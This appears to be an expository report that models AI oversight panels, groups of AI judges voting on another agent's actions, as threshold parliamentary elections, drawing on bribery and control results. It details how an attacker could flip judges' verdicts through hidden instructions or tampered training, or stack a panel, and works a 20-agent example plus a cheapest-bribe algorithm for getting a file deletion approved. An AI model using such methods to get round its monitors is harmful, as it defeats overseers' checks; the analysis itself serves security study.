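# Bribery and control in proportional parliamentary elections as a model of manipulated AI oversight votes

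## Elections, electoral thresholds and computational hardness

Computational social choice is the part of computer science that treats voting rules as algorithms and studies how much computation it takes to work out an election's result or to change it. Much of the field studies how hard it is for an attacker who knows everybody's votes and has a limited budget to find a set of changes that produces the result they want. For most of its history, the field studied this problem in elections with a single winner, such as a presidential election. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies it in parliamentary elections, where several parties share the seats and usually no party can govern alone.

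The voters in such a model can be AIs. An oversight panel is a group of AI models or agents that each give a verdict on an AI system's output or action, with a voting rule to combine the verdicts. Designers use several models because an input that fools a single judge defeats the whole check. Several judges help as long as they fail on different cases. If three models each wrongly approve a bad action 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority wrongly approves it only 2.8% of the time, but independence is a large assumption. A panel that decides by vote also gives an attacker votes to change and a membership list to tamper with, and the election literature might help in studying both.

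### The threshold and active votes

In party-list proportional representation each voter picks one party, and parties receive seats in proportion to their votes. Many countries add an electoral threshold, a minimum share of the vote that a party needs before its votes count towards representation. The purpose is to keep very small parties out of parliament. Votes for parties that reach the threshold are active votes, and all other votes drop out of the calculation. A party's share of the active votes is therefore

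votes for the party ÷ votes for all parties that reach the threshold

and it is zero for a party that falls short. Barr and colleagues use this share as a stand-in for seats and leave aside how a real parliament rounds it to whole numbers.

In an election with 100 voters, three parties and a 10% threshold, suppose party A gets 48 votes, B gets 43 and C gets 9. C misses the threshold by one vote, so its nine votes are discarded and 91 active votes remain. A now holds 48 of the 91, or 52.7%, which gives it a majority in parliament that it did not have among the voters. B and C won 52 votes together, but only B's 43 count, so their joint share is 47.3%. If one voter switched from A to C, all ten of C's votes would count and the joint share of B and C would rise to 53%, an increase of more than five percentage points. Without a threshold, the same switch would raise it by one point.

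### Manipulation, bribery and control

Suppose that B and C have agreed to govern together and somebody wants the pair to hold at least half of the active votes. (The objective in *Coalition Tactics* has this shape: a fixed coalition should reach a target share, and in one variant a favoured party inside it should do well too.)

A single voter could bring this about. If one B supporter votes for C instead, B has 42 votes, C has 10, every vote is active and the pair holds 52%. The voter gets a better government by not voting for their favourite party. Researchers call it manipulation when a voter or group of voters casts insincere votes to get a preferred outcome. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) began the computational study of manipulation.

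An organiser can also change the structure of the election by adding or deleting voters or candidates, which the same three researchers studied in 1992 under the name "control". In the parliamentary model, each voter ranks all the parties and votes for the highest-ranked one on the ballot. If the organiser removes C from the ballot, its nine voters move to their second choice. If all nine rank B second, B gets 52 of 100 votes, but if they rank A second, A gets 57 and the organiser has made things worse. Adding one C supporter to the electoral roll also fails, because C then has 10 of 101 votes, or 9.9%. Adding a second gives C 11 of 102 votes and takes it over the threshold.

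Research on bribery came last, starting with *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006). In bribery, an outsider with a limited budget pays some of the existing voters to vote differently. Where the bought votes go can matter more than how many are bought. An outsider who moves A supporters to B needs three of them for a majority (46 of 91 active votes, 50.5%), while moving one A supporter to C is enough (53 of 100). Faliszewski and his coauthors were surprised that nobody seemed to have studied the complexity of bribery before. They also cautioned that "Bribes are simply payments" and that the term implies no moral failing in those who take them. The mathematics is the same whether the outsider persuades, pays or corrupts voters, provided that each changed vote has a price.

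In this literature, "manipulation" means only voters' own insincere voting, but Barr and colleagues use "manipulator" for any outsider who tries to change the result. Their manipulator is the briber when changing votes and the chair when changing the set of voters or parties.

### From impossible to infeasible

Computational hardness matters in voting because, for most purposes, no voting rule is immune to abuse. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to rules that choose one winner from ranked ballots without using chance and have at least three possible outcomes. Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their way, or open to manipulation, meaning that in some election some voter does better by misreporting a preference.

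For example, suppose nine people vote, the candidate with the most first places wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. Four vote for A, four vote for B, and the ninth prefers C, then B, then A. If the ninth voter honestly votes for C, A and B tie and A wins. Voting for B instead elects B, whom the ninth voter prefers to A.

The theorem applies only to votes with more than two possible outcomes. When the ballot offers just "approve" and "reject", simple majority voting gives no voter a reason to lie. This helps a panel with a yes-or-no question only a little, because an outsider can still pay for votes and an organiser can still choose the voters. The theorem also deals with single winners, not seat shares. Strategic voting in parliamentary elections has a separate literature, which Barr and colleagues trace to work by Arkadii Slinko and Shaun White.

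Bartholdi and colleagues accepted that every voting rule can be manipulated in some elections and asked how long a voter would need to work out how. They found that for many familiar rules a voter can do so quickly. Suppose a voter knows all the other ballots and wants candidate c to win. The voter puts c first, then looks for any candidate who can take the next place without overtaking c, puts that candidate there, and repeats. If nobody fits, no ballot will make c win. This procedure works for plurality (most first places wins), the Borda count (points according to position on each ballot), and Copeland's method (victories minus defeats in head-to-head contests). With n candidates, it takes at most n rounds, each with at most n recalculations of the score.

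Bartholdi and colleagues then proved that finding a successful insincere ballot is NP-complete under a rule called "second-order Copeland", although counting the votes remains easy. The rule, which chess federations have used in nearly this form to break ties, picks the tied candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. The simple procedure fails here because moving a favourite up the ballot can change the scores of the rivals' defeated opponents and so help the rivals. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that such a rule, though manipulable in principle, might be safe in practice. That is disputed, because NP-completeness describes only the worst cases, but the idea set the programme for the field.

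### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, here roughly the number of voters and parties. A problem is in P, for polynomial time, if some algorithm solves every instance in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Researchers treat such problems as tractable. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps soon becomes too slow to use, because the number of steps doubles each time n grows by one.

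NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is quick to check given the evidence. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the idea with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Bribery is usually in NP for the same reason. The hard part is finding which voters to pay and how they should vote, but given a list of both, anyone can add up the prices, count the votes and see whether the plan works.

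A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would therefore also give a fast way to solve X, so a reduction from a problem believed to be hard is evidence that Y is hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

Faliszewski and colleagues give a short reduction from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the list 3, 4, 5, 6, which adds up to 18, the reduction builds an election with two candidates, p and c, and four voters, one for each number. Each voter's number is both the weight of their ballot and the price of bribing them. All four prefer c. The briber wants p to win, a tie counts as a win, and the budget is 9.

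p needs weight 9 to tie. Each unit of weight costs one unit of money, so the briber must spend exactly 9 on voters whose weights add up to 9. Bribing the voters with weights 4 and 5 achieves this. If the weights were 3, 4, 5 and 8 and the budget were 10, no group of voters would add up to 10, so no bribe would work. The election can be bribed exactly when the weights can be split into two groups of equal total weight, so a fast method for all elections of this kind would also solve Partition quickly.

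Small changes to the set-up make this hardness disappear. If every vote has the same weight and price, the briber can solve the problem in polynomial time by buying one vote at a time from whichever candidate is winning, until p wins or the money runs out. Faliszewski and colleagues show that the plurality problem stays in P when votes differ only in price or only in weight, and becomes NP-complete when they differ in both. Anyone relying on a hardness result therefore has to check that the real election has the feature that produced it.

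### The status of P versus NP

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says the question is still open and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson was more hopeful a week earlier, writing in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

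Aaronson wrote his post in response to a run of results by AI systems, including proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that this does not settle P versus NP, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs, and the proof offers no technique for dealing with the full power of computation.

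Fortnow and Aaronson both expect P ≠ NP to be true and differ over when a proof will arrive, so their disagreement matters less for elections than it might seem. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP. But other widely held beliefs about hardness have just failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch on Computational Complexity, discusses three of them. One was that no algorithm could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps, but Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992.

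Gasarch's case for P ≠ NP has support that this conjecture lacked, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He finds that more persuasive than the long record of failed attempts, though he says it is not a proof. The reductions in the election papers are theorems and will stay true whatever happens, but they could stop being a good reason for reassurance.

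### Hardness when one number is small

An attacker often wants to make only a few changes. If a chair can delete at most k parties, the problem may be easy when k is small, even if the ballot is long. Parameterised complexity studies such cases by expressing running time as a function of both the input size n and the parameter k.

A problem with parameter k is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where n is the input size, f can be any computable function, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. For example, a host may want to drop at most k guests from a party so that no two of those remaining have quarrelled. At least one guest in every quarrelling pair has to go, so an algorithm can pick a pair, try dropping each of the two in a separate branch, and repeat the process in each branch with the guests who remain. After k rounds there are at most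 2ᵏ branches to check. The exponential factor in the running time depends only on k, and a longer guest list adds only a modest amount of work to each branch.

The clique problem, finding k people in a social network who are all friends with one another, seems to be different. The obvious method is to try every group of k people, which takes on the order of nᵏ steps, so k is in the exponent. The table compares the growth rates for k = 10 on a machine performing a billion steps per second.

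| Number of steps | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 0.008 milliseconds | 0.125 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2ᵏ · n | 0.02 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| nᵏ | 2.8 hours | 3.1 years | 3,200 years |
| 2ⁿ | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as clique with k as the parameter, under reductions that keep the new parameter small whenever the old one is. A problem is W[2]-hard if it is at least as hard, in the same sense, as choosing k people so that everyone else is a friend of at least one of them. Every W[2]-hard problem is also W[1]-hard, and researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Barr and colleagues prove both kinds of hardness for adding or deleting parties.

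A small attack on a small ballot is still easy to find despite these hardness results. With thirty parties and a limit of three deletions, there are 4,060 groups of three to try, which a computer can do quickly. W[1]-hardness concerns how the work grows as the ballot and the number of deletions grow together.

The belief behind it, that clique is hard, has also lost one of its supports. Researchers used to derive the difficulty of clique from the exponential time hypothesis, which conjectures that 3-SAT (deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true) takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis held, no algorithm could do much better than nᵏ for clique. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than exponential, though still far slower than polynomial. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential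 Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. That still seems to be the case for clique, as he wrote in his December post on Computational Complexity that nobody knows a significantly faster algorithm than trying all the groups.

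## An oversight panel described as a parliamentary election

Barr and colleagues describe an election by a set of parties P, a set V of n voters, and each voter's strict ranking of all the parties. Each vote goes to the voter's highest-ranked party on the ballot, so the lower rankings matter only when somebody interferes. They determine where votes go if a party leaves the ballot, and in some kinds of bribery the price of a vote depends on how far a party has to move up the voter's ranking.

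### What the manipulator wants and can do

The threshold τ is a fraction of all n voters, so a party needs at least τn votes, rounded up to a whole number. Let s(p) stand for party p's share of the active votes, and s(C) for the combined share of the parties in the coalition C. The joint objective, J, is

s(C) ≥ φ

where φ is the target for the coalition, such as one half. Some manipulators also have a favourite party inside the coalition, p₁, perhaps because the largest partner usually leads the government. For them there is a second condition, the favoured-party objective:

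s(p₁) ≥ ρ · s(C)

Here ρ is the smallest share of the coalition's votes that the manipulator will accept for p₁. J+F requires both inequalities. Setting ρ to zero turns J+F into J, so a fast algorithm for J+F also solves J, and a proof that J is hard also applies to J+F.

The second condition can make an attack more expensive. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Aumann and Kraus, 2025), an earlier paper on bribery alone, gives an example with 100 voters and a 20% threshold. Party X has 35 votes, Y has 15 and Z has 50. The briber wants X and Y to hold at least half of the active votes, but Y misses the threshold, so the pair holds only 35 of 85, or 41%. An X voter costs $1 to bribe and a Z voter costs $2. The cheapest plan is to pay five X voters to vote for Y, which costs $5 and gives the pair 50 of 100 votes. X then has 30 of the pair's 50 votes, or 60%. If the briber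 also wants X to have at least 61% of the pair's votes, the cheapest plan is to move three X voters and two Z voters to Y, which costs $7 and gives X 32 of the pair's 52 votes, or about 61.5%.

The total price of a briber's changes must stay within a budget B. The chair cannot change the rankings, but can delete voters or add them from a fixed pool of "spoiler voters", and each deletion or addition has a cost. The term is a little misleading, because these voters need not spoil the election. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) more clearly calls the existing voters "registered" and the spoiler voters "unregistered". The chair knows how the unregistered voters would vote and decides which of them to register. The chair can also delete up to k parties, or add up to k from a pool of spoiler parties, which every voter has already ranked.

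In each case, the computational problem is to decide whether any set of changes within the limit meets the objective. Some versions are easy to solve and others are hard.

### An election with 75 voters

Barr and colleagues illustrate the two objectives with an election in which the chair may delete one party. The coalition consists of p₁, c₁ and c₂, and the opposition of o₁ and o₂. The 75 voters fall into five groups.

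| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | p₁ | o₁ |
| 10 | c₁ | o₁ |
| 20 | o₁ | c₁ |
| 20 | o₂ | c₂ |
| 5 | o₁ | p₁ |

The threshold is 15%, so a party needs 12 votes. The chair wants the coalition to hold at least half of the active votes and p₁ to hold at least half of the coalition's share. At the start, c₁ misses the threshold with 10 votes and c₂ has none, so p₁ is the only coalition party that meets it.

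| Party deleted | Coalition's active votes | All active votes | Coalition's share | p₁'s part of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 65 | 31% | 100% |
| o₁ | 55 | 75 | 73% | 45% |
| o₂ | 40 | 65 | 62% | 50% |
| c₁ | 20 | 75 | 27% | 100% |
| c₂ | 20 | 65 | 31% | 100% |

Deleting o₁, the biggest opponent, looks like the obvious move. It does the most for the coalition, and p₁ gains five votes from it. But c₁ gains twenty and overtakes p₁, so the favoured-party objective fails. Deleting o₂ sends its twenty voters to c₂, which lifts the coalition to 62% and leaves p₁ with exactly half of the coalition's votes. No other deletion meets both targets. (Deleting p₁ itself would leave the coalition with no active votes at all.)

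The plan works only because c₁ stays below the threshold. If the threshold were 13%, c₁'s ten votes would meet it, and deleting o₂ would give the coalition 50 of 75 active votes. This would raise the coalition's share to 67% but lower p₁'s part to 40%, and no single deletion would meet both targets. A manipulator who favours one party can therefore benefit when some of the coalition's own votes don't count.

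### Agents as voters and verdicts as parties

Barr and colleagues do not discuss AI, and nobody seems to have applied their model to AI oversight. The two translations that follow are original to this report, so *Coalition Tactics* is not evidence that they are correct.

The closest published work, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), concerns leaderboards. It treats test datasets as voters and AI models as candidates, with each dataset ranking the models by their scores. Training a model on a dataset moves the model up that dataset's ranking, which has the same effect as paying a voter to promote a candidate. The paper proves that, for any rule that uses only the rankings and never penalises a model for moving up, choosing which datasets to train on is exactly a known bribery problem. No such proof exists for treating an oversight panel as a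 parliamentary election, and that comparison depends on how well the parts of a panel match the parts of an election.

In the first version, each agent on the panel is a voter and each possible verdict is a party. The coalition is the set of verdicts that let the action go ahead. The ballot needs more than two options, because with only "approve" and "reject" the coalition would be a single party. Such ballots are realistic, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have moved beyond a choice between approving and rejecting. One of its examples is LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which offers "approve", "edit" and "reject" for each use of a tool.

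Human reviewers make those decisions, but automated checks have similar options. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that inspects an AI agent's actions before they run and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, review or block. The action runs under "allow" and "warn", so those two would form the coalition. However, when the program's fixed rules and its language-model judge disagree, it applies the more severe verdict instead of holding a vote.

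Panels that do vote often use the same ballot as the election model, in which each voter chooses one option. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety behaviour of fine-tuned models, three language-model judges label each response and the most common label wins, with a rule for breaking ties. The paper also reports results under a second rule, which gives a response the desirable label if at least one judge chose it. With the same votes, this rule made the repair look more successful on models with one to two billion parameters.

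Judges of this kind return one verdict and no ranking. A designer could ask each agent for a ranking, or derive one from the probabilities it assigns to the different verdicts. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters suggests a similar method for having several language models write a text together, in which they vote on each next word and each model's probabilities serve as its ballot. The election model also assumes that an agent whose first choice disappears from the ballot moves to its second. Language models may not do this reliably, because changing the list of options also changes the prompt.

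The threshold becomes the smallest share of agents that must return a verdict for that verdict to count. Real panels are less likely to have a threshold than any other part of the model. A designer might add one to stop one or two confused agents from influencing the result, but it has no effect on a small panel. A 15% threshold excludes a verdict with a single vote only if the panel has at least seven agents, and with three judges the threshold would have to be above one third to exclude one. Whether a panel has a threshold matters because two kinds of bribery are easy without one and NP-hard with one.

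The briber's budget could represent a limit on an attacker's computing time, number of attempts or risk of getting caught. The attacker might change agents' verdicts by hiding instructions in the material they read, tampering with their training, or rewriting the proposed action until they approve it. Barr and colleagues add up a separate price for each voter. This is doubtful here because one hidden instruction may sway several similar agents at once, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of such judges are correlated.

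The chair is whoever runs the panel, or an attacker who has gained access to its settings. Spoiler voters are agents the chair could add to the panel, and spoiler parties are verdicts the chair could add to the ballot.

An experiment with human judges suggests that choosing the voters can be a powerful attack. In *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026), Liu, Guo and Conitzer study an organiser who decides which people judge which chatbot responses for safety. Every judgment is honest, everyone judges the same number of responses as before, and every response gets the same number of judges as before. The organiser uses only people's past judgments to send each response to those most likely to call it unsafe. If Alice is strict about health and Bob about politics, Alice gets the response about health and Bob gets the one about politics.

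The team then trained a model on the resulting judgments and tested it on new responses. In the set-up with by far the largest effect, the model flagged 72% of them as unsafe, compared with 16% when judges were assigned without using their past judgments. In three other set-ups the increase was between five and nine percentage points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues' organiser swaps judges between cases, while Barr and colleagues' chair adds or deletes them, but both need to know how each judge tends to vote. That should be easier to learn about AI agents than about people, since anyone with access to an agent can test it on thousands of cases.

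Other work treats AI models as voters without an outside manipulator. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives a model a set of preferences and a voting rule, and tests whether it finds a false ballot that leads to a result it prefers. This is manipulation in the narrow sense, in which the voter misreports its own preferences. *AgentCity* (2026), which designs a legislature of AI agents, points out that an earlier comparison of voting rules for language models used only sincere agents and never tested hostile blocs.

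### Blocs of agents as parties in a council

The second version is closer to a literal parliament. Suppose a standing council of AI agents rules on many actions over several months. Its parties are blocs of agents that share a supplier, an underlying model or a set of instructions, and each bloc holds seats in proportion to the votes it won.

This resembles an idea from moral philosophy. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that someone unsure which moral theory is right should do what an imaginary parliament would decide. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. They credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies it to AI with an example in which utilitarianism gets 40% of the delegates, and Kantianism and virtue ethics get 30% each.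 According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), such a parliament might be able to restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a human could.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a version with language models as delegates and tested the part that scores answers to moral questions. Its error measure was 57% lower than a single model's, but some of the gain may have come from worked examples that were included in the delegates' prompts and not in the single model's.

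None of these parliaments has an electorate. The designer's beliefs fix the number of seats, so there is nobody to bribe. The election model needs voters. These could be the organisations that use the AI system, each voting for the bloc it trusts most. Alternatively, each percentage point of the designer's belief could count as one voter, and an attacker who persuaded the designer to shift five points from one theory to another would count as bribing five voters.

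Newberry and Ord's main example shows how a threshold would affect such a council. A diner called Kira divides her belief among four moral views, giving them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The 30% and 20% views both permit linguine with clams, so if their delegates vote for it, it gets exactly half of the votes. Newberry and Ord don't use a threshold, but a 15% threshold would remove the smallest view's delegates and give linguine 50 of the remaining 90 votes, or 56%.

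They also favour an unusual voting rule in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under that rule, a manipulator with the joint objective would aim for a particular probability of success. The delegates can also bargain and trade votes before each decision. Barr and colleagues leave out bargaining and assume that known political agreements have fixed the coalition in advance, so their model suits a council only if the same blocs reliably vote together.

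| In the election | Agents as voters | Blocs in a council |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | An agent on the panel | An organisation that helps to choose the council |
| Party | A possible verdict | A bloc of agents |
| Coalition | The verdicts that let the action go ahead | The blocs that vote together to approve |
| Favoured party | The verdict that the manipulator likes best, such as approval without conditions | The manipulator's own bloc |
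| Threshold | The share of agents that a verdict needs in order to count | The share of votes that a bloc needs in order to get seats |
| Budget | The most that the manipulator can spend on changing verdicts or the panel's membership | The most that the manipulator can spend on winning over organisations or changing who may vote |
| Spoiler voters | Agents that the chair could add to the panel | Organisations that the chair could allow to vote |
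| Spoiler parties | Verdicts that the chair could add to the ballot | Blocs that the chair could allow to stand |

An attacker would probably gain more from rigging a council election than from attacking a panel, because one rigged election would affect every decision until the next. The first version is still the better worked example, because it is closer to the panels people already build and its voters are the AI agents.

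### A panel of 20 agents

Suppose a panel of 20 AI agents has to decide whether another agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a set of files. Each panel member votes for one of four verdicts, and a verdict needs 15% of the votes, or three, to count.

| Verdict | Agents that rank it first | Their second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 8 | Not specified |
| Approve with logging | 2 | Approve |
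| Hold for a human | 3 | Approve with logging |
| Reject | 7 | Not specified |

If the most common verdict won, the panel would approve the action by eight votes to seven and the manipulator would not need to intervene. We assume instead that the action goes ahead only if the two approving verdicts together hold at least 60% of the active votes. The manipulator's objective is then J with φ = 60%, and the coalition is "approve" and "approve with logging". A manipulator who also wanted to avoid a record could add the favoured-party objective, with "approve" as p₁.

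"Approve with logging" is one vote short of the threshold, so its two votes drop out and 18 active votes remain. The coalition holds eight of them, or 44%. Without the threshold it would hold ten of 20, or 50%, which is still not enough.

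## How hard it is to change votes

On the panel of 20 agents, a manipulator who can change verdicts can raise the coalition's share by changing just one agent's verdict, but only certain changes work. The table lists them all. A verdict needs at least three votes to count.

| Change | Approve | Approve with logging | Hold | Reject | Coalition's share of active votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
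| Hold to approve with logging | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hold to approve | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Reject to approve with logging | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Reject to approve | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Approve to approve with logging | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Hold to reject | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Approve with logging to approve | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 of 19 (47%) |

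Switching one vote from "hold" to "approve with logging" is the only single change that reaches the 60% target. It brings "approve with logging" up to three votes, so the two votes already there start to count, and it brings "hold" down to two, so those two stop counting. Changing one "reject" to "approve" gets the coalition only to 50%, even though it seems like a bigger change. That is no further than changing one "hold" to "reject". A briber who made only reject-to-approve changes would need three to reach the target.

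Without a threshold, the coalition would start with 10 of 20 votes and need 12, so the briber would have to change two votes. The threshold makes this attack cheaper. Barr and colleagues prove that a threshold can also make the cheapest attack much harder to find in larger elections, though only for some ways of pricing votes.

### Four ways of pricing a vote

The simplest price structure is one price for all, where every changed vote costs 1 and the briber wants to change as few as possible. With a price per voter, voter i charges a fixed amount πᵢ, which may differ between voters. Under both structures, a bribed voter will submit any ranking the briber likes. On a panel, this fits an attacker who takes control of an agent, perhaps by replacing its instructions, and can then make it return any verdict.

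Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), in *Swap Bribery*, argued that voters may accept a small change to their ballot more readily than a complete one, so the price should depend on the size of the change. Listing a price for every possible ranking is impractical, because ten parties already allow more than 3.6 million rankings. They therefore priced the smallest possible change, a swap of two neighbours on the ballot. If swᵢ(p, q) is voter i's price for lifting party q from below p to above it, the price of a new ranking is

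the sum of swᵢ(p, q) over all pairs where q was below p and is now above it

The cheapest way to turn the old ballot into the new one is to swap, exactly once, each pair whose order differs between them. Each of these pairs has to swap at least once, and Elkind and colleagues show that some sequence of neighbouring swaps swaps each of them only once and never swaps any other pair.

Swap prices suit an attacker who has to persuade an agent through argument. If the attacker wants "approve with logging" and the agent ranks it second, behind "hold", one swap is enough to put it first. If the attacker wants "approve" and the agent ranks "reject" first and "approve" last of four options, it takes three swaps.

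Coalition-shift prices are more restrictive because the briber can move only coalition parties, and only upwards. Voter i charges sᵢ(x) for x steps, where sᵢ can be any non-decreasing function. The original version had a single preferred candidate, and Elkind and colleagues compared it to a campaign that promotes its own candidate without discussing the merits of the others. Barr and colleagues extended it to coalitions and let coalition parties overtake one another.

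That last freedom matters when the coalition has a favoured party. In their earlier paper on bribery, Barr and colleagues describe an election with 16 voters and a threshold of two votes. The favoured party has five votes, its partner one and the opposition ten. The briber has $3 and wants the coalition to hold half of the active votes and the favoured party to hold three quarters of the coalition's. Three voters charge $1 for a single step, and every other change costs at least $5. The only plan that works moves two opposition voters to the favoured party and one of the favoured party's own supporters to the partner. The favoured party then has six votes, its partner two and the opposition eight.

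### Buying whole votes

When a payment buys the whole vote, Barr and colleagues' algorithm finds the cheapest bribe in polynomial time, even with a threshold and a favoured party. It avoids trying every set of n voters, which would take about 2ⁿ steps, by first taking votes away and then deciding which parties should get them. These steps can be separated because the briber can give a bought vote to any party, regardless of who the voter is or what they charged.

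The method is dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers in a table and uses them to solve larger versions. T is the number of votes a party needs to reach the threshold.

1. Sort each party's voters by price. The cheapest way to take ℓ votes from a party is to buy its ℓ cheapest voters.
2. For each opposition party and each ℓ, record how many active votes the party has left. This is the number of remaining votes if that is at least T, and zero otherwise. Then combine the opposition parties one at a time, to get the lowest price f(D, ℓ, a) of taking ℓ votes from a set of parties D and leaving them with exactly a active votes between them.
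3. Do the same for the favoured party's partners, but also keep track of d, the number of loose votes that they get back. The table gives the lowest price of taking ℓ votes from the partners when d returned votes can bring them to exactly a active votes.
4. Combine the two tables. For each combination, give d loose votes to the partners and the rest to the favoured party. If the partners need more loose votes than the briber has bought, buy the missing ones from the favoured party's own cheapest voters. Check whether the favoured party reaches the threshold, whether both objectives hold and whether the total price is within the budget.

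No loose vote ever has to go to the opposition, because giving it to the favoured party is always at least as good. The rule for adding another opposition party j to the set D is

f(D ∪ {j}, ℓ, a) = the minimum, over all ℓ′ and a′, of f(D, ℓ′, a′) + f({j}, ℓ − ℓ′, a − a′)

The algorithm tries every way of splitting the ℓ purchases and the a remaining votes between party j and the parties already in the table, and keeps the cheapest.

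Suppose that the three "hold" agents on the panel cost $5 each and everyone else costs $1. The opposition's table begins as follows.

| Votes taken from the opposition | Active votes left to the opposition | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 |
| 1 | 9 | $1 (from "reject") |
| 1 | 7 | $5 (from "hold") |
| 2 | 8 | $2 (both from "reject") |
| 2 | 7 | $10 (both from "hold") |
| 2 | 6 | $6 (one from each) |

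"Approve with logging" needs one more vote to reach the threshold. Moving a single vote from "hold" is still enough, giving the coalition 11 votes against seven, but this now costs $5. Moving two votes from "reject" costs only $2. If the briber gives one to "approve with logging" and one to "approve", the coalition has 12 votes against eight, which is exactly 60%. The cheapest bribe now changes two votes instead of one. The table contains both options, so no one has to guess which is better.

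The algorithm runs in polynomial time because its tables record how many votes the briber has bought, not which ones. The largest table, the partners' table, has at most (n + 1)³ entries for each party. Each entry is a minimum over at most (n + 1)³ ways of sharing the numbers, so with m parties the work is at most about m · n⁶ steps. This crude bound is large for a national election, but it is a fixed power of n. The threshold adds only one comparison for each party and count, to decide whether to record the party's votes or a zero.

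### Paying by the swap

Under swap and coalition-shift prices, the price of a vote depends on which party it goes to, so the briber has to choose the voters and their new parties together. This is still easy without a threshold. Every vote then counts, so the result depends only on k₁, the number of votes for the favoured party, and k₂, the total for its partners, however that total is split among them. The remaining n − k₁ − k₂ votes go to the opposition.

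For each voter, Barr and colleagues calculate the lowest price of moving the favoured party, a partner or an opposition party to the top of the ballot. One of these three prices is always zero. They then treat the choice of bribes as a minimum-cost-flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to send a given quantity through a network of one-way pipes, each with a capacity and a price per unit.

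The cheapest way to bribe n voters so that three groups of parties receive k₁, k₂ and n − k₁ − k₂ votes can be found by treating votes as flow through a network of pipes. One pipe runs from the source to each group, with a capacity equal to the number of votes that group should receive. A pipe of capacity one runs from each group to every voter, and using it costs what that voter charges to support the group. A free pipe of capacity one runs from each voter to the exit. Sending n units through the network fills all three pipes at the source and gives every voter exactly one vote. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, some cheapest flow uses only whole units, so no voter has to be split between groups.

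Polynomial-time algorithms for this problem are well known. Barr and colleagues solve one network for each pair (k₁, k₂) that meets both objectives, then check whether any solution fits the budget. The number of pairs grows as n² and is at most 231 for 20 agents.

A briber with only the joint objective does not need the network and can simply sort opposition voters by their price for joining the coalition and buy the cheapest. When the briber also has a favoured party, buying the cheapest vote first can cost more than necessary. Suppose the briber needs one more vote for the favoured party and one for a partner. Voter X charges $1 to join the favoured party and $2 to join the partner, while voter Y charges $2 and $5. If the briber takes X's $1 offer, they must pay Y $5 to join the partner, for a total of $6. Sending X to the partner and Y to the favoured party costs $4.

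### What the threshold changes

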